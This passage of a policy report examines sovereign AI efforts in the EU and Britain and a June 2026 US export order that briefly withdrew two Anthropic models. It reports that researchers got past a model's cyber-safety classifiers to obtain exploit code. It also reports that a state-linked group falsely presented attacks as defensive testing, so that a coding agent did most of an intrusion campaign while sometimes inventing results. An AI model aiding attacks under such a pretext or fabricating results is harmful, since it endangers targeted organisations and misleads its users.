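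That last promise is hard to believe given the size of the prize. According to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*, a commentary, EUROPA gets up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. If the whole network has 60,000 suitable chips, EUROPA's share would be up to 1,500 chips, or about 13 million chip-hours. At the speed the Swiss team achieved when it trained Apertus, that would allow about 1.4 × 10²⁵ calculations if every hour went into one successful run, somewhat fewer than outside estimates for GPT-4. Domyn may add computing time of its own, but a model with 400 billion parameters will not necessarily perform well, as South Korea's teams found.

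The newest plan, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), focuses less on chatbots than earlier plans did. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026. It appears to be the laboratory that CFG had expected to start in the first quarter of 2026. Under the plan described in Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the states form a consortium that pools their public computing time and becomes the shareholder of a non-profit company. The company hires the researchers, chooses projects and divides the computing time among them. It will study models that predict how a physical scene changes after an action, new training methods, simulation, and tools for scientific discovery.

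EFAI comes closer to CERN than anything else the EU has tried. Its founders estimate its initial resources at over €1 billion, including about €800 million over five years from private partners. The partners include the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German group that owns Lidl. Their contribution is a mix of money, computing time and engineers, but nobody has published the proportions. AMD has an interest in getting researchers to write software for its chips instead of Nvidia's.

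The seven states are also considering 100 million chip-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, slightly more than the number in the main part of Switzerland's Alps computer. This would be generous for research if enough of the chips are in one place for large experiments. The founders want both open science and new companies, but they haven't yet settled the licences, which will determine which aim takes priority. The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

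### Mistral as everyone's national champion

France relies on Mistral for its national model instead of training its own. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the company in Paris in 2023. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. Luxembourg's government and Singapore's defence ministry have also made agreements with Mistral. ABEJA in Japan and Sarvam in India adapted its open-weight models.

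A ministry in Luxembourg that replaces an American model with one from Mistral, a French company, still depends on a foreign supplier. But France and Luxembourg both belong to the EU's single market and are subject to its Court of Justice, so the ministry is much less likely to be cut off from a French model than from an American one.

Model quality is the weaker part of the arrangement. In December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion per token. Mistral reported that the model debuted sixth among open models in a ranking based on users' votes. By the summer of 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski described Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba as the leaders in open weights. Most Europeans use American models. The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026) puts the share at between 70 and 80 per cent.

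Mistral is trying to reduce its dependence on rented computers. AI Central reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. On 2 December it also agreed with ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, to develop more European computing capacity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

A privately owned national champion can also be sold abroad. The Canadian company Cohere acquired Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known developer, in April 2026. Mistral is somewhat better protected because ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025 and the French government can block foreign takeovers of sensitive companies. Neither safeguard requires Mistral to keep publishing its models' weights.

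### Delays, electricity and American chips

Bidders complain most about the delays. In November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027, and told everyone to recreate their applications under new links. Jan Kavalírek, who works on a bid for the Czech company České Radiokomunikace, told Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement didn't look very professional, and that Europe needed to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the delay to member states needing time to complete their budget procedures. That is a fair reason, though the Commission could have asked for budget commitments before it opened the bidding. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* later reported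 that the deadline for large sites had also been extended, to 30 December, to give bidders more time.

Electricity may matter more in the long run, and Chatham House warns that its cost can determine whether a commercial AI service succeeds. If each processor draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with 100,000 of them would use about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year. Every extra €50 per megawatt-hour would then add about €66 million to the annual bill. Over five years, that equals a third of the maximum EU contribution to a large site. Telia's consortium is responding by choosing locations where low-carbon power is available, and Chatham House notes that cold countries such as Sweden and Finland need less energy for cooling. But the EU has reserved the three large sites for Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and industrial power is expensive in at least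 Germany and Italy.

Nearly all the processors will be American, an objection Stan (2026) raised in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* on the day the tender opened. The Commission replied that consortia may buy from any supplier in Europe or a like-minded country and may set aside part of their orders for European start-ups (CDE Almería, *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*). It has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, but an American export order would override them. Europe's better protection is probably ASML, because American chip designers depend on factories that can't make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. Using that leverage would also hurt Europe, so it is more useful for deterring an export order than for responding to one.

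The last common objection is that the EU spreads its money too thinly, over 19 factories and then up to seven gigafactories. As in China, clusters far apart are hard to combine for one training run, because the chips must exchange results constantly. Telia's consortium argues that its four-country design draws on several sources of power and doesn't rely on any one site or supplier. This is a good argument for inference, where each request can go to whichever site is free, but a much weaker one for training a frontier model.

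The EU took the opposite risk in the model competition by giving the whole prize to one consortium. AI Central points out that there is no fallback if EUROPA fails.

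## January 2025 to June 2026: Britain returns to sovereign AI, now as an investor

In January 2025 Britain returned to the aim of building sovereign AI, which it had largely dropped in November 2023. The government promised a team to support British companies at the frontier of AI, and in April 2026 it launched a £500 million fund that can buy shares in them. Ministers now wanted private companies to build products that customers would pay for, with the state as a part-owner and a supplier of compute. They no longer talked of building foundation models through a taskforce.

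### The plan of January 2025

After Labour won the July 2024 election, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Matt Clifford for a national AI plan. Clifford had advised the previous government on setting up its taskforce. DSIT published his fifty recommendations on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Most of them concern data centres, public data, skills and the use of AI in public services. In the last, he proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI.

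Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He expected AI to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029 if progress continued at the rate of the previous five years, and thought that whoever decided how the systems worked would have great influence over everyone else. But the leading companies were so far ahead that he did not expect private investors alone to fund a new challenger for at least two or three years. He concluded that the state would have to do more, and suggested Japan's industry ministry, MITI, and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s as models.

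He called this an asymmetric bet. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from its new data centres and engineers, but if it continued and Britain had no stake, other countries would make the important decisions. That is a good argument for investing in compute and skills, which are useful either way. It is less convincing for buying shares in a challenger to OpenAI, because they may be worth nothing if the challenger fails, however fast AI advances.

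Clifford also thought Britain needed three kinds of compute. The public sector would own or allocate "sovereign" compute, private companies would own "domestic" compute in Britain, and allies would share "international" compute. Sovereign compute would almost certainly be the smallest of the three, but the government could direct it to research, start-ups or critical services when the market failed to supply them. He proposed expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, and DSIT accepted the target.

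The target is less ambitious than it sounds. Clifford assumed that the need for compute would keep growing fourfold a year, which over five years comes to

4⁵ = 1,024

If the resource grew twentyfold while needs grew a thousandfold, it would cover about a fiftieth of the share of needs that it covered at the start. Clifford described the expansion as running to stand still. He expected each pound to buy eight times as much computing by 2030, so the chips would cost only about two and a half times as much as before. He also expected the larger resource to train several models a year, which is plausible for models like the one Switzerland built.

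Kyle told MPs that the new team would have the agility of the Vaccines Task Force, according to UK Parliament. Ministers had made the same comparison in April 2023. In the January 2026 update to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a year after the original, the government counted 38 of the 50 actions as complete. The fund did not start until three months later.

### Two supercomputers and four memoranda

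The main machine for these plans is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which the previous government had ordered for the AI Research Resource. It has about 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. Switzerland's Alps has twice as many of the same chips. The government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, and the University of Bristol runs it.

In August 2024 the new government cancelled £800 million for the exascale computer promised to Edinburgh and another £500 million for the AI Research Resource, saying that its predecessor had announced the projects without setting the money aside. The supercomputing researchers who had distrusted the £900 million pledge in 2023 were right. Clifford left non-AI supercomputing out of his plan, but urged ministers to decide on the exascale computer as soon as possible. SCL's *UK Government issues response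 to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) reports that they first extended the life of Edinburgh's existing machine, Archer2. In June 2025 they promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in the city. British researchers had lost almost a year, and a company choosing where to train its models could reasonably wonder whether the government would keep its next promise.

The sovereign AI team started by signing non-binding memoranda of understanding with four foreign companies during 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia from the United States, and Cohere from Canada. The memoranda covered training, the companies' British offices, research on AI security and the use of AI in public services. According to the University of Cambridge, the team aims to invest in national champions, create British AI assets such as datasets, and make Britain the partner of choice for frontier companies.

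The first and third aims can conflict. A department that adopts Claude or ChatGPT under a memorandum of understanding has less reason to buy from a British start-up, which needs early customers to grow. The Cambridge researchers ask whether the result is sovereignty or "managed dependence", and propose requiring foreign partners to transfer knowledge and develop technology jointly. Those terms would be hard to negotiate with companies that have far more to invest than the government. In September 2025, alongside a technology deal between Britain and the United States, Microsoft alone announced £22 billion of investment in British infrastructure, 44 times the size of the government's later fund.

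### What a fund can do

Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, launched the Sovereign AI Fund on 16 April 2026. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) promised "the speed of venture with the strength of the nation state". James Wise, a venture capitalist, chairs the fund, and an independent committee chooses its investments without ministers' approval.

The 2023 taskforce could pay for infrastructure and procurement, but it had no brief to own companies. A fund can buy shares, so taxpayers gain if a company succeeds. Suppose it puts £20 million into each of 25 companies. If 20 of them fail and four just return the money, the last must return £420 million, or 21 times the amount invested in it, for the fund to break even. Private venture funds work on similar odds. A minister who had to defend each failure in Parliament would find those odds hard to accept, which is a good reason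 for an independent committee.

The fund can also put off deciding whether to invest. By the launch it had signed five deals giving it a right of first refusal when a company next raises money. Cosine, which makes AI coding tools, gave it an option to join the next round, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026). In effect, the state helps a company with compute now and decides whether to buy a stake after seeing how it does. Until then it owns no stake, and the price will be higher if the company has done well.

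Compute is the most unusual part of the offer. Each start-up can get up to 1 million free chip-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The full amount is worth $2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Six companies received compute at the launch, and Kendall said thirty more were in the pipeline. If all 36 got the full amount on Isambard-AI, they would use 36 million chip-hours, about three-quarters of the machine's annual capacity. AISI has priority on the AI Research Resource, and university researchers also need it, so most companies will probably get much less than the maximum.

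The state can also act as an early customer. The fund helps its companies find government contracts, though it can't make a hospital or ministry buy from them. In November 2025 ministers promised to buy up to £100 million of AI chips from British start-ups once the chips met an agreed standard. A promise like this helps a start-up with few other customers raise private money before it has a product.

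The smaller benefits include visa decisions within one working day, ten free visas for researchers, and money for the legal fees of foreign companies that want to become British.

| Company | What it does | Known support by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Systems for running advanced AI | Shares |
| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns by trial and error | Shares |
| Cosine | AI that writes and edits code | Compute, and an option to invest |
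| Prima Mente | AI for biology and brain disease | Compute |
| Doubleword | Cheaper ways to run AI tasks | Compute |
| Cursive | AI for live content on the internet | Compute |
| Odyssey | Models that predict how a scene will change | Compute |
| Twig | Automated laboratories that design microbes | Compute |

The fund may have bought shares in two more companies by the end of June, since the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, dated 30 July, describes the chip designer OLIX as the fifth such investment.

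This list is sensible for a venture fund, but it is not a plan for a British frontier model. Sovereign AI's *Our mission* sets the fund the goal of building globally leading AI companies in a few promising sectors. A company that designs microbes can meet that goal, and if it succeeds it might be worth far more to Britain than a mediocre chatbot. But it would not help a ministry that had lost access to Claude. A small shareholding also does not keep a company in British hands. To do that, the government would need to use its separate legal power to block takeovers on national security grounds.

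### Lumen Sovereign

Of the companies on the list, Cosine comes closest to the old idea of a British model. On 8 June 2026 the three-year-old company announced a coalition to help design Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier AI model. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, attributes the word "frontier" to Cosine. The model did not yet exist, so nobody outside the company had tested it.

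The thirteen members include BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems, Babcock, the London Stock Exchange Group and the Alan Turing Institute. The British arms of France's Thales, Italy's Leonardo and Spain's Telefónica Tech are also members. In their memoranda with Cosine, the members agreed to help define what the model should do and what security and governance it needs. This gives Cosine expert advice and an association with well-known organisations, but the announcement includes no orders.

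Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, called the American coding tools Cursor and Claude Code outstanding, but said that many of his customers can't legally use them. A company writing software for a warship, for example, may need a model that runs on its own machines with no internet connection. Cosine designs its products to work this way. It also wants Lumen to investigate suspected money laundering, test cyber-defences and coordinate clinical trials.

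Training will take place on Isambard-AI. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) gives a budget of 500,000 chip-hours, which the whole machine could supply in less than four days. The larger Apertus model took over 6 million hours on the same type of chip. At the speed the Swiss team achieved, Cosine's budget would allow about 5 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a fortieth of the outside estimates for GPT-4.

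Cosine plans to stretch this budget by "upcycling" a mixture-of-experts model, which usually means copying the expert networks inside a trained model to make a larger one, then training further so that the copies learn different things. The larger model starts with most of the smaller one's capabilities. Cosine is aiming for 1 trillion parameters, with 49.2 billion active per token. By the rule of thumb used for the Korean models, its budget would cover about 1.8 trillion training tokens, compared with about 10 trillion for SK Telecom's A.X K1.

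It matters a great deal whose model Cosine starts with, but the June announcement doesn't name one. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Lumen is not an adaptation of an existing open-source checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). That is hard to reconcile with upcycling, unless Cosine first trains a smaller model of its own. In that case, a result near the frontier would be very surprising, because the whole project has so little compute. Starting with strong foreign weights could produce a good model, but much of its ability would be imported.

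Cosine's previous model, Lumen Outpost, was an import of that kind. Cosine fine-tuned it from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the model's documentation, *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* (2026). Cosine's *Introducing Lumen Outpost* reports that this training raised the score from 22.7 to 29.4 per cent on Vibe-Bench, which measures whether a coding model keeps to its task and does what it says it will. So Cosine can, by its own measure, improve an existing model, and a defence company could run the result on its own machines without sending anything to China. South Korea's ministry, which eliminated Naver over one borrowed component, would not have accepted Lumen Outpost as a national model.

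Cosine originally aimed to finish Lumen Sovereign in late 2026. On 1 July, Cosine was still in what it called the design phase, and its *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026) asked the public what the model should be able to do. Vodafone Business joined the coalition three weeks later. At that point, Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* still described the training as something Cosine expected to do.

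By late November, Cosine had published a roadmap but no test results. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* still described Lumen as "planned", with an enlarged model due in the third quarter of 2026, early access for coalition members in the fourth, and a commercial launch in early 2027. A few months' delay is normal for a new model, but a government should not cite Lumen as evidence of national capability until someone outside the coalition has tested it.

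### Who gains from owning the models?

At London Tech Week, on the day of Cosine's announcement, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised £400 million for sovereign compute. He argued that Britain must stay in control of the technology underpinning its economy, according to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*. At the price of Isambard-AI, £400 million would buy about 9,600 chips and the building to house them. The economic case for such spending rests on claims about profits, skills and investors.

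Supporters' first claim is that profits go to the countries whose companies own the models. Once a model has been trained, its owner can sell access to thousands of customers and keep whatever they pay above the cost of running it. After Google bought London's DeepMind in 2014, Britain kept many well-paid jobs and the tax on them, but the profits from DeepMind's models belong to the shareholders of an American company.

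However, most of the gains may go to the people who use AI. Clifford said that adopting it could benefit the British economy by £400 billion by 2030. That figure is probably too high, since it comes from a consultancy's report on Google's impact in Britain. But even the government's own figures imply smaller gains from ownership. The Cabinet Office suggests that 5 per cent of the world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue in the early 2030s, much of which would go on manufacturing costs.

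*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a book Clifford cites in his footnotes, supports the objection. In it, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy. Japan led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, yet the United States got more growth from computers because its companies used them more widely.

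Which side is right depends largely on competition between developers. If several of them sell equally good models, or publish the weights, prices will fall towards the cost of running the models, and a hospital in Leeds will keep most of the benefit. If one or two developers pull far ahead, they can charge much more, and a share in one of them will be valuable. In 2026 American and Chinese companies were competing hard, and several published strong open-weight models, which supports the case for use. But if a government waits to invest until competition has disappeared, the shares will be very expensive.

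The second claim is that skills and suppliers cluster around the companies that build models. Engineers learn things during a large training run that are never published, and they take that knowledge to their next employer. Clifford wanted this "learning by doing" to happen in Britain. DeepMind is good evidence that it does. David Silver, who led its work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, one of the fund's first investments. Because DeepMind is foreign-owned, it is also evidence that Britain can gain these skills without owning the company.

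The most expensive suppliers, the chip designers, are mostly American. Isambard-AI, a national facility, uses Nvidia chips in a system built by HPE, another American company. Cosine says Lumen has "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", which has to mean infrastructure operated by someone abroad.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that companies such as Nvidia have turned sovereignty into a product. They compare these companies with the foreign oil companies that held exclusive rights over land in the Middle East in the twentieth century, when the host states were formally sovereign but foreigners controlled the industry. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to obtain a resource, whereas AI companies are selling one. Their most useful suggestion is to measure how much technology a project transfers.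 For Isambard-AI, that would mean counting the people in Britain who can now run a large training job, or design part of the next machine, and couldn't before.

The fund's later investments in British chip designers partly address this problem. If OLIX succeeds, more of the money for the next machine could stay in the country. But British designers still depend on foreign factories to make advanced chips, and a start-up's first product is a risky choice for a national supercomputer.

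The third claim is that private investors put too little into both the companies and the clusters because they can't collect all the benefits. Suppose a project costs £100 million, will probably earn its owners £90 million, and gives other British firms trained staff and ideas worth £30 million. The country would gain £20 million from the project, but no private investor would fund it. A subsidy of a little over £10 million would change that. But if the owners could expect to earn £120 million, they would go ahead anyway, and the subsidy would be wasted.

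It isn't obvious that British AI start-ups are short of private money. In her launch speech, Kendall listed "the most venture capital in Europe" among Britain's strengths. OLIX was already worth more than $1 billion when the state invested, and it raised a "nine-figure" sum from all its backers together (the announcement doesn't give the exact amount or the currency). Clifford's argument was about building a challenger to the leading AI companies, a bigger project that investors might well refuse to fund. But £500 million spread over many start-ups does little to fund such a challenger.

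Governments also choose firms badly. MITI, Clifford's example, delayed Sony's attempt to license the transistor in the early 1950s because officials doubted that the company could use it. The economists Richard Beason and David Weinstein studied Japanese industries from 1955 to 1990 and found that support had gone disproportionately to slow-growing ones and had not made them more productive. Britain's closest precedent is Inmos, a chip company that the state founded in 1978 and sold in 1984 after heavy losses. Many of its engineers stayed in Bristol, where other chip companies later started, including Graphcore, which Japan's SoftBank bought in 2024.

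The growth of the companies that Chinese state funds backed suggests that the record isn't uniformly bad. The British fund's independence should protect it from the worst political choices, and investing alongside private funds gives it a second opinion. But strong private interest in a company, which makes it safer for the state to invest, also means the company needs the state's money less.

A shortage of customers may be a bigger problem than a lack of capital. The Cambridge researchers cite the AI start-up Tract, whose founders closed it after two years and called the British market too small, fragmented and resistant to change. A public contract would have helped Tract more than another investor. Speakers at London Tech Week acknowledged that public bodies still rely heavily on American-owned systems, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*.

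ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* reports that Cosine, BT and other companies later asked Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, for at least £20 billion over five years in public investment, purchase guarantees and co-investment. That is forty times the fund, and the companies could expect to receive some of it. They also want a faster route for government departments to buy sovereign AI, which would cost much less and show whether officials want to use what British companies are building.

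## June 2026: a withdrawn model and the argument from dependence

On 12 June 2026, four days after Cosine announced Lumen Sovereign, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. Supporters of national AI had long warned that a foreign government might cut off access in this way, and the order gave other governments a practical reason to want a model of their own. The United States probably didn't mean to hurt its allies, and it relented within three weeks.

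### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyber-attack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

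Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way round these safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government heard about their report, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious it was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a narrow technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known.

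Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same attack code. The company had an obvious interest in that result. But the government lifted its order after Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the trick in over 99 per cent of cases, which is more consistent with a minor fault than with a cyber weapon.

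The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Washington time. Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that sent "hi" to Fable about once a minute, and the last reply came shortly before 9:59 that evening. The order therefore took less than five hours to reach users. 9to5Mac reported that new sessions ran on an older model, Opus 4.8, or on whatever default the user had chosen, while sessions already in progress ended with an error.

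The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reversed his first letter with two more. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for named organisations, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the rest of the requirement, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

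| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

Anthropic secured the settlement by promising to give American officials earlier access to important new models, lend them technical staff during tests and set aside compute for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

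### How a conversation became an export

American export law lets the Commerce Department restrict what companies send abroad. The department normally publishes a rule and invites comments first, but it can act much faster by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

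*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is a strange basis for an order that covered all foreigners, including civilians from allied countries such as Canada.

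The law also counts some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company in Texas hands a controlled chip design to a visiting Indian engineer, it has made a "deemed export" to India. But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that using Fable involves one. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights, design and source code stay with Anthropic.

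The department had itself said, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

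The government could reply, for one, that access can leak some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But a skilled engineer can similarly reconstruct part of a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports.

Rozenshtein also suggests another reply, which is that an answer may itself count as technology if it contains what someone needs to build a controlled item, such as attack software. This would justify blocking those answers. But to justify blocking every question from foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't tell the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about that.

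On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. The department withdrew the order a week later, which left the legal question open and the department free to issue another order.

### Why Anthropic could not pick out the foreigners

The order defined foreigners by legal status and took effect at once, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. It could see an email address, a payment card and roughly where a request came from, none of which establishes citizenship. For example, it could not use location to distinguish a Brazilian student in Boston from an American there, or an American on holiday in Rome from an Italian. Nationality was even harder to check for business accounts, because one company may send thousands of employees' questions through a single account.

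The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, which was perhaps its least sensible part. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could keep researchers away from the model they were supposed to repair.

### Paris, London and elsewhere

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, that week. According to SecurityWeek, President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He spent the summit trying to restore access to the models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks with other leaders and AI companies about using advanced models through "trusted partners". Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) that he expected results within weeks.

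In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note written that month, the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, wanted more than access. It called for frontier research in Europe, using part of the public supercomputers' capacity, and for public buyers to prefer European suppliers. It also saw a chance to recruit foreign engineers whom the order had shut out of their own company's work. The council warned that hosting American services in French data centres would not protect anyone from a shutdown. It cited the earlier case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost the use of American digital services after Washington sanctioned him in 2025.

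Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House all weekend for an exemption, The Next Web reported. Although AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, used the shutdown to argue for British capacity, without mentioning the United States. TechYes (2026) quotes him as saying that Britain treats other threats to its sovereignty "with deadly seriousness" but hasn't yet learned to treat this one the same way.

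Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described governments turning to sovereign AI in response. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, reported panic in Europe and delight among Chinese developers of open models. European alternatives remained scarce, however, as Mukherjee and Marchandon noted the same week in *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*.

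The law professor Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was probably a security measure, well judged or not, and shouldn't be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. The sequence of events mostly supports him. A report of a fault came first, the order named one company's models, and the government withdrew the order after the fault was repaired. The motive made no difference to a hospital in Lyon while the model was unavailable, but it matters for predicting the next such order. A government that acts out of fear of hackers will do so when a new kind of attack appears, which is a bad time to lose a defensive tool.

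### The argument from dependence

Supporters of national models now had an argument with a real example in it. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Frontier models matter for cyber defence.
2. A state that is home to the developers can cut off foreign users.
3. Attackers will keep comparable tools.
4. So a state that relies on foreign models may have to defend itself with worse tools than its attackers have.
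5. So it should build its own.

Unlike the American case for a race, this argument does not depend on anyone winning decisively. Woodward and Rogoyski defend something close to its first four steps but reject the fifth for nearly every state.

#### Do defenders need the frontier?

The first premise is already true for some defenders. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

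Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested public models on a simulated attack against a company's network. Over eighteen months, the share of the attack that the best model could complete rose from almost none to more than half. A full attempt cost about £65. If these results carried over to real networks, a hospital could rehearse an attack on itself every week for about £3,400 a year.

Most hospitals have more basic problems, though. Successful intrusions still rely mainly on unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet, and fixing these doesn't require a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on such basics almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model. Much of the daily work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which updates to install first, doesn't need the best model either. Security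 may also be limited more by how quickly staff can fix flaws than by how many they can find. A ministry that can fix thirty flaws a month gains little from a tool that finds two hundred instead of one hundred.

The events of June are weaker evidence for this premise than people assumed. Most foreigners lost Fable, which had been available for three days and was designed to refuse much security work. Mythos was the serious cyber tool, but few organisations anywhere had it. An open letter reported by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, complained that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". That is a fair complaint in the case of the Glasswing partners, but no attack is publicly known to have succeeded because a defender had lost either model.

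#### How easily can a producer state cut off access?

The second premise needs no speculation after 12 June. What remains uncertain is how often it will happen and for how long.

The prospect of lost revenue is one restraint on cutting off foreign customers. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and customers who leave may be slow to return. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects it will be hard to convince them that the United States is a reliable supplier. But the government can order a withdrawal even though the companies lose the revenue. Lost sales did not delay the shutdown, though they may help explain why it lasted only eighteen days.

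The other restraint was accidental. Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones, so Americans lost the models too, and the government had to answer to them. That protection may not last. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's guide, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish a user's nationality. If they install such controls, the next order could cut off only foreigners, who can't vote in American elections.

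Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a measure once it has worked, so June may not be the exception that some people expect. There is already some evidence that the government can influence a release without sending a letter. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer, at officials' request, launched its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. China could restrict its companies' future models in the same way, so a state that switched to Chinese suppliers would only change which government it depends on.

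A different objection is that export controls on software don't work. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread anyway, and Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that Washington can't stop the spread of frontier AI this way either. They may well be right in the long run, but a state might still have to wait, say, two years for an equivalent model.

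#### What do the attackers have?

The third premise is the weakest as it stands. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The group told the model that the work was defensive testing, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the group had to check everything because the model sometimes made up results.

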